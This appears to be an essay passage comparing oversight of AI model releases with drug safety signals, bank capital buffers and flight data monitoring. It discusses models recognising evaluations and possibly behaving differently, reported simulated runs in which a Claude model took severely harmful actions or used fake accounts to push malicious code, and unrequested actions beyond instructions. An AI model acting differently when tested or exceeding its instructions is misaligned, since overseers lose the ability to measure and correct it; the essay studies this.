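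*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the correlation between AI forecasters' errors. It was 0.68 for agents that shared a model, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding more agents barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent forecasters can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 1.5. Agents built on different models had a lower correlation of 0.40, but ten of them were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent forecasters.

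These correlations concern answers to the same questions. Real users set different tasks, so a million sessions can still give a good estimate of how often one release exceeds its instructions on the work people give it. Those sessions are much weaker evidence about conditions that haven't come up yet. If a new tool triggers a fault, every copy may show it on the same day.

This affects the drug screen's arithmetic. In the invented example of incident reports, the fifth release raised an alarm with 60 reports of unrequested actions, against 120 for the earlier releases. If those reports came in batches of ten, each batch from a single cause, there would be only 6 separate problems in the fifth release and 12 in the earlier ones. The ratio would still be 2.1, but the square root term in the formula would rise from 0.16 to 0.50, and the lower bound would fall from 1.5 to about 0.8, which is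 too low to raise an alarm.

Grouping reports by cause before counting them would correct for much of this, just as drug assessors remove duplicate reports. A shared fault also has advantages, because investigators can often reproduce it on another copy and one fix can reach every user.

Deciding how much correlation to assume is harder. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the answer depends on what the analyst counts as independence and on which models and questions are compared. Hard questions produce shared mistakes even among models with nothing else in common. Still, using a second company's model as a reviewer may add less independence than it seems to. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

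The drug screen is the most vulnerable of the three precedents when reports share a cause, because its confidence interval treats each report as an independent observation. Finance had the same problem from the start, because many of its crises came from one shock.

### A rise that customers want

A painkiller's effect on the heart is an unwanted side effect, but many people buy an AI agent so that it will work without them. A long unattended run can therefore be both a selling point and a reason for review. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists among the model's achievements a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took it 30 hours. If most of that time was unattended, the run lasted about fifteen times as long as the specimen trigger's highest level of 120 minutes.

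The financial precedent handles this quite well. Credit pays for houses and factories, so regulators respond to a high credit gap by having banks hold a larger cushion against losses rather than by banning lending. A developer could likewise respond to longer unattended runs with tighter permissions or better backups, without shortening the runs.

The developer would still need a second measure to show whether the extra autonomy was doing harm. The rate of unrequested actions can also depend on whether the developer divides by sessions or by hours. In a hypothetical product, two successive releases each take 12 unrequested actions per 1,000 sessions, but sessions last 20 minutes in the first release and 40 in the second. The rate per session stays the same, while the rate per 1,000 hours falls from 36 to 18. A company that chose between the two after seeing the results could report whichever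 looked better.

 This difference damages the drug precedent most, because a side effect is unwelcome by definition and autonomy isn't.

### When a model recognises a test

People adjust to thresholds too. Banks can move lending into forms that a narrow measure of credit doesn't count, and pilots who know the recorder is running may fly with its limits in mind. But the recorder runs on every flight, so the baseline and the new readings come from pilots who are equally aware of it. An AI developer often takes its baseline from tests before release, and a model may behave differently in those tests than with real users.

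On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which covers its tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs. This figure does not measure how often the model was sure of this or how often it changed its behaviour.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026) describes one way to study what makes a model suspect a test. Researchers collected tasks that AISI staff had given Claude Code in their normal work, and reran summaries of them inside the test software. They also ran scenarios that gave the model a chance to sabotage research. If a model takes the rerun work for a test, the clue is probably in the software, but if it suspects only the sabotage scenarios, the clue is more likely in the tasks. The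 case study came before Mythos 5.2, so the 96% may come from a different set-up.

Other models can recognise tests as well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 session records. Given one test record and one record of real use, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the best 89%, where guessing would give 50%. In each commercial family, the newest model did best. However, these models were asked to make the distinction, and a model may not consider it unprompted.

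A model's silence about being tested also doesn't show that it is unaware of the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models differed between tests and ordinary requests, yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of this difference. The developer of the Beam model gives the same warning about its own results in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

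The effect of test awareness on behaviour is much less certain. Kaplan cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

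To see why the direction matters, suppose two releases both exceed their instructions in 8% of real sessions. The first recognizes 30% of tests as tests, and the second recognizes 96%.

| | First release | Second release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate in real use | 8% | 8% |
| Measured rate if the model oversteps in 2% of tests it recognises | 6.2% | 2.2% |
| Measured rate if the model oversteps in 15% of tests it recognises | 10.1% | 14.7% |

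In the middle row, the second release looks far safer although nothing has changed for users. In the last row, it looks less safe, which could happen if a model acts more recklessly in situations it classifies as harmless to real people. A developer that doesn't know which row applies can't correct the baseline.

Using only the runs in which the model never considered that it might be in a test wouldn't solve this. If the model considered it in 96% of 500 runs, only 20 runs would be left, and even if all 20 were clean, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

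The dispute over why newer Claude models did better in replays of the July incident is an example of the same difficulty. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or test recognition. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model because its output so often included statements that it was being tested.

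Williams and colleagues offer the best workaround so far. They took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and had an unreleased model write the next response. Test awareness was then close to its level in ordinary use. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. In the subset of cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts.

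Its estimates of the rates themselves were less dependable. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of one kind of cheating, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce. The method also produces only one response at a time, so it can't show how long an agent would work unattended.

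Of the three analogies, the one with flight data monitoring weakens most if a developer substitutes staged tests for recordings of ordinary work. A baseline from real sessions avoids much of this problem, but the developer can collect it only after release. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

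### Reviews that outlast the release

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The gaps were 84 and 69 days. The table compares the shorter gap with the time a review or its remedy takes.

| Process | Approximate time | Multiple of 69 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU drug signal, from validation to recommendation | 5 months | 2.2 |
| Notice before banks must hold a larger buffer | 12 months | 5.3 |
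| Significant flight event, from flight to validation | Up to 37 days under the new targets | 0.5 |
| Specimen AI trigger, with 15 days to validate and then 60 to decide | 75 days | 1.1 |

Even with the specimen trigger, the decision could come six days after the next model is released. Tools and default settings can also change between models, which leaves even less time. More testing before release isn't an easy solution either. Some testers say they now get far less time with each model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

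Regulators can act before they finish investigating, though, as the EMA's committee did with the chikungunya vaccine. An AI developer can move even faster, because one update can restore an approval step for every user of its product. A 75-day review is less of a problem if the developer does this before investigating. The financial timetable is the least useful to copy, because about five models would come out during a year's notice.

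### Who can demand the data?

The EMA can require a drug company to supply its trial results, and a central bank can make a capital buffer binding, but outsiders who examine AI models often need the developer's consent. eWeek reports that Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing, although the institute did test an early version of Mythos 5.2. Gaps like this make it hard to establish a trend across releases.

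METR investigated a separate group of incidents, in which a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet during tests. It could read transcripts from outside the period in question and talk to staff, who were free to share confidential information. But this access depended on an agreement with Anthropic that initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides consented. Outsiders also can't easily repeat a developer's own tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depended on internal tools or on settings unavailable to the public, a practice it describes as common in the industry.

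The EU's AI Act gives one outside body, the European Commission, the power to demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine developers that refuse, but no measured level of autonomy obliges it to use these powers.

Aviation is the closest match because airlines also review their own flight data, but they have a legal duty to do so, and regulators can inspect the programme. The drug analogy is weakened most by the difference in authority. Drug safety screening is useful largely because the people who run it can get more data from the company and then change the terms on which the drug is sold.

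### Incidents that nobody wants to report

The developer, the customer and the employee who was supposed to be watching all have some reason not to report an unrequested action. A report can delay the developer's next release, embarrass the customer and expose the employee.

Disproportionality still works when many reports are missing, as long as they are missing evenly. If half of all reports were never filed, the ratio of 2.1 in the earlier example would stay the same. But if the only missing reports were half of the fifth release's reports of unrequested actions, there would be 30 instead of 60, and the ratio would fall to about 1.0. A threshold based on the number of reports also has a flaw, which is that it singles out the most candid developer. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents a month, and one reports 60 while the other reports 15. A limit of 30 would trigger a review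 of the first developer only.

The drug precedent is vulnerable here because it relies on voluntary reporting. Flight data monitoring avoids some of this problem by recording every flight automatically and protecting the crew from punishment. Agent logs could work the same way if someone outside the product team can read them. Disclosure does happen, as AISI and Anthropic both published accounts of the July incident, but a government institute had discovered it and the developer could not have kept it secret.

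### If the first disaster is the worst

Rofecoxib, the 2007–08 financial crisis and the collision over the Potomac all did terrible harm, but each led to changes. A severe enough AI failure might leave less opportunity to learn from it.

Thresholds lose much of their value when a single miss does that much damage. Suppose one reading in 10,000 conceals a severe failure, and each failure does damage equal to the cost of a million reviews. Reviewing every reading would take 10,000 reviews to find each failure, at a hundredth of the cost of the damage. A threshold could do better only if it caught more than 99% of such failures, even with no false alarms. No screen described here comes near 99%. With stakes this high, it makes more sense to keep some safeguards in place all the time, as many countries now do with bank capital.

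Near misses might still give warning, as they do in aviation, where "pull up" alerts are far more common than crashes. They will do so only if small failures come before large ones and have similar causes. Anthropic is not certain that this will happen, and its August risk assessment lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Finance is the weakest guide to a sudden failure, because economists could set its thresholds only after dozens of banking systems had failed.
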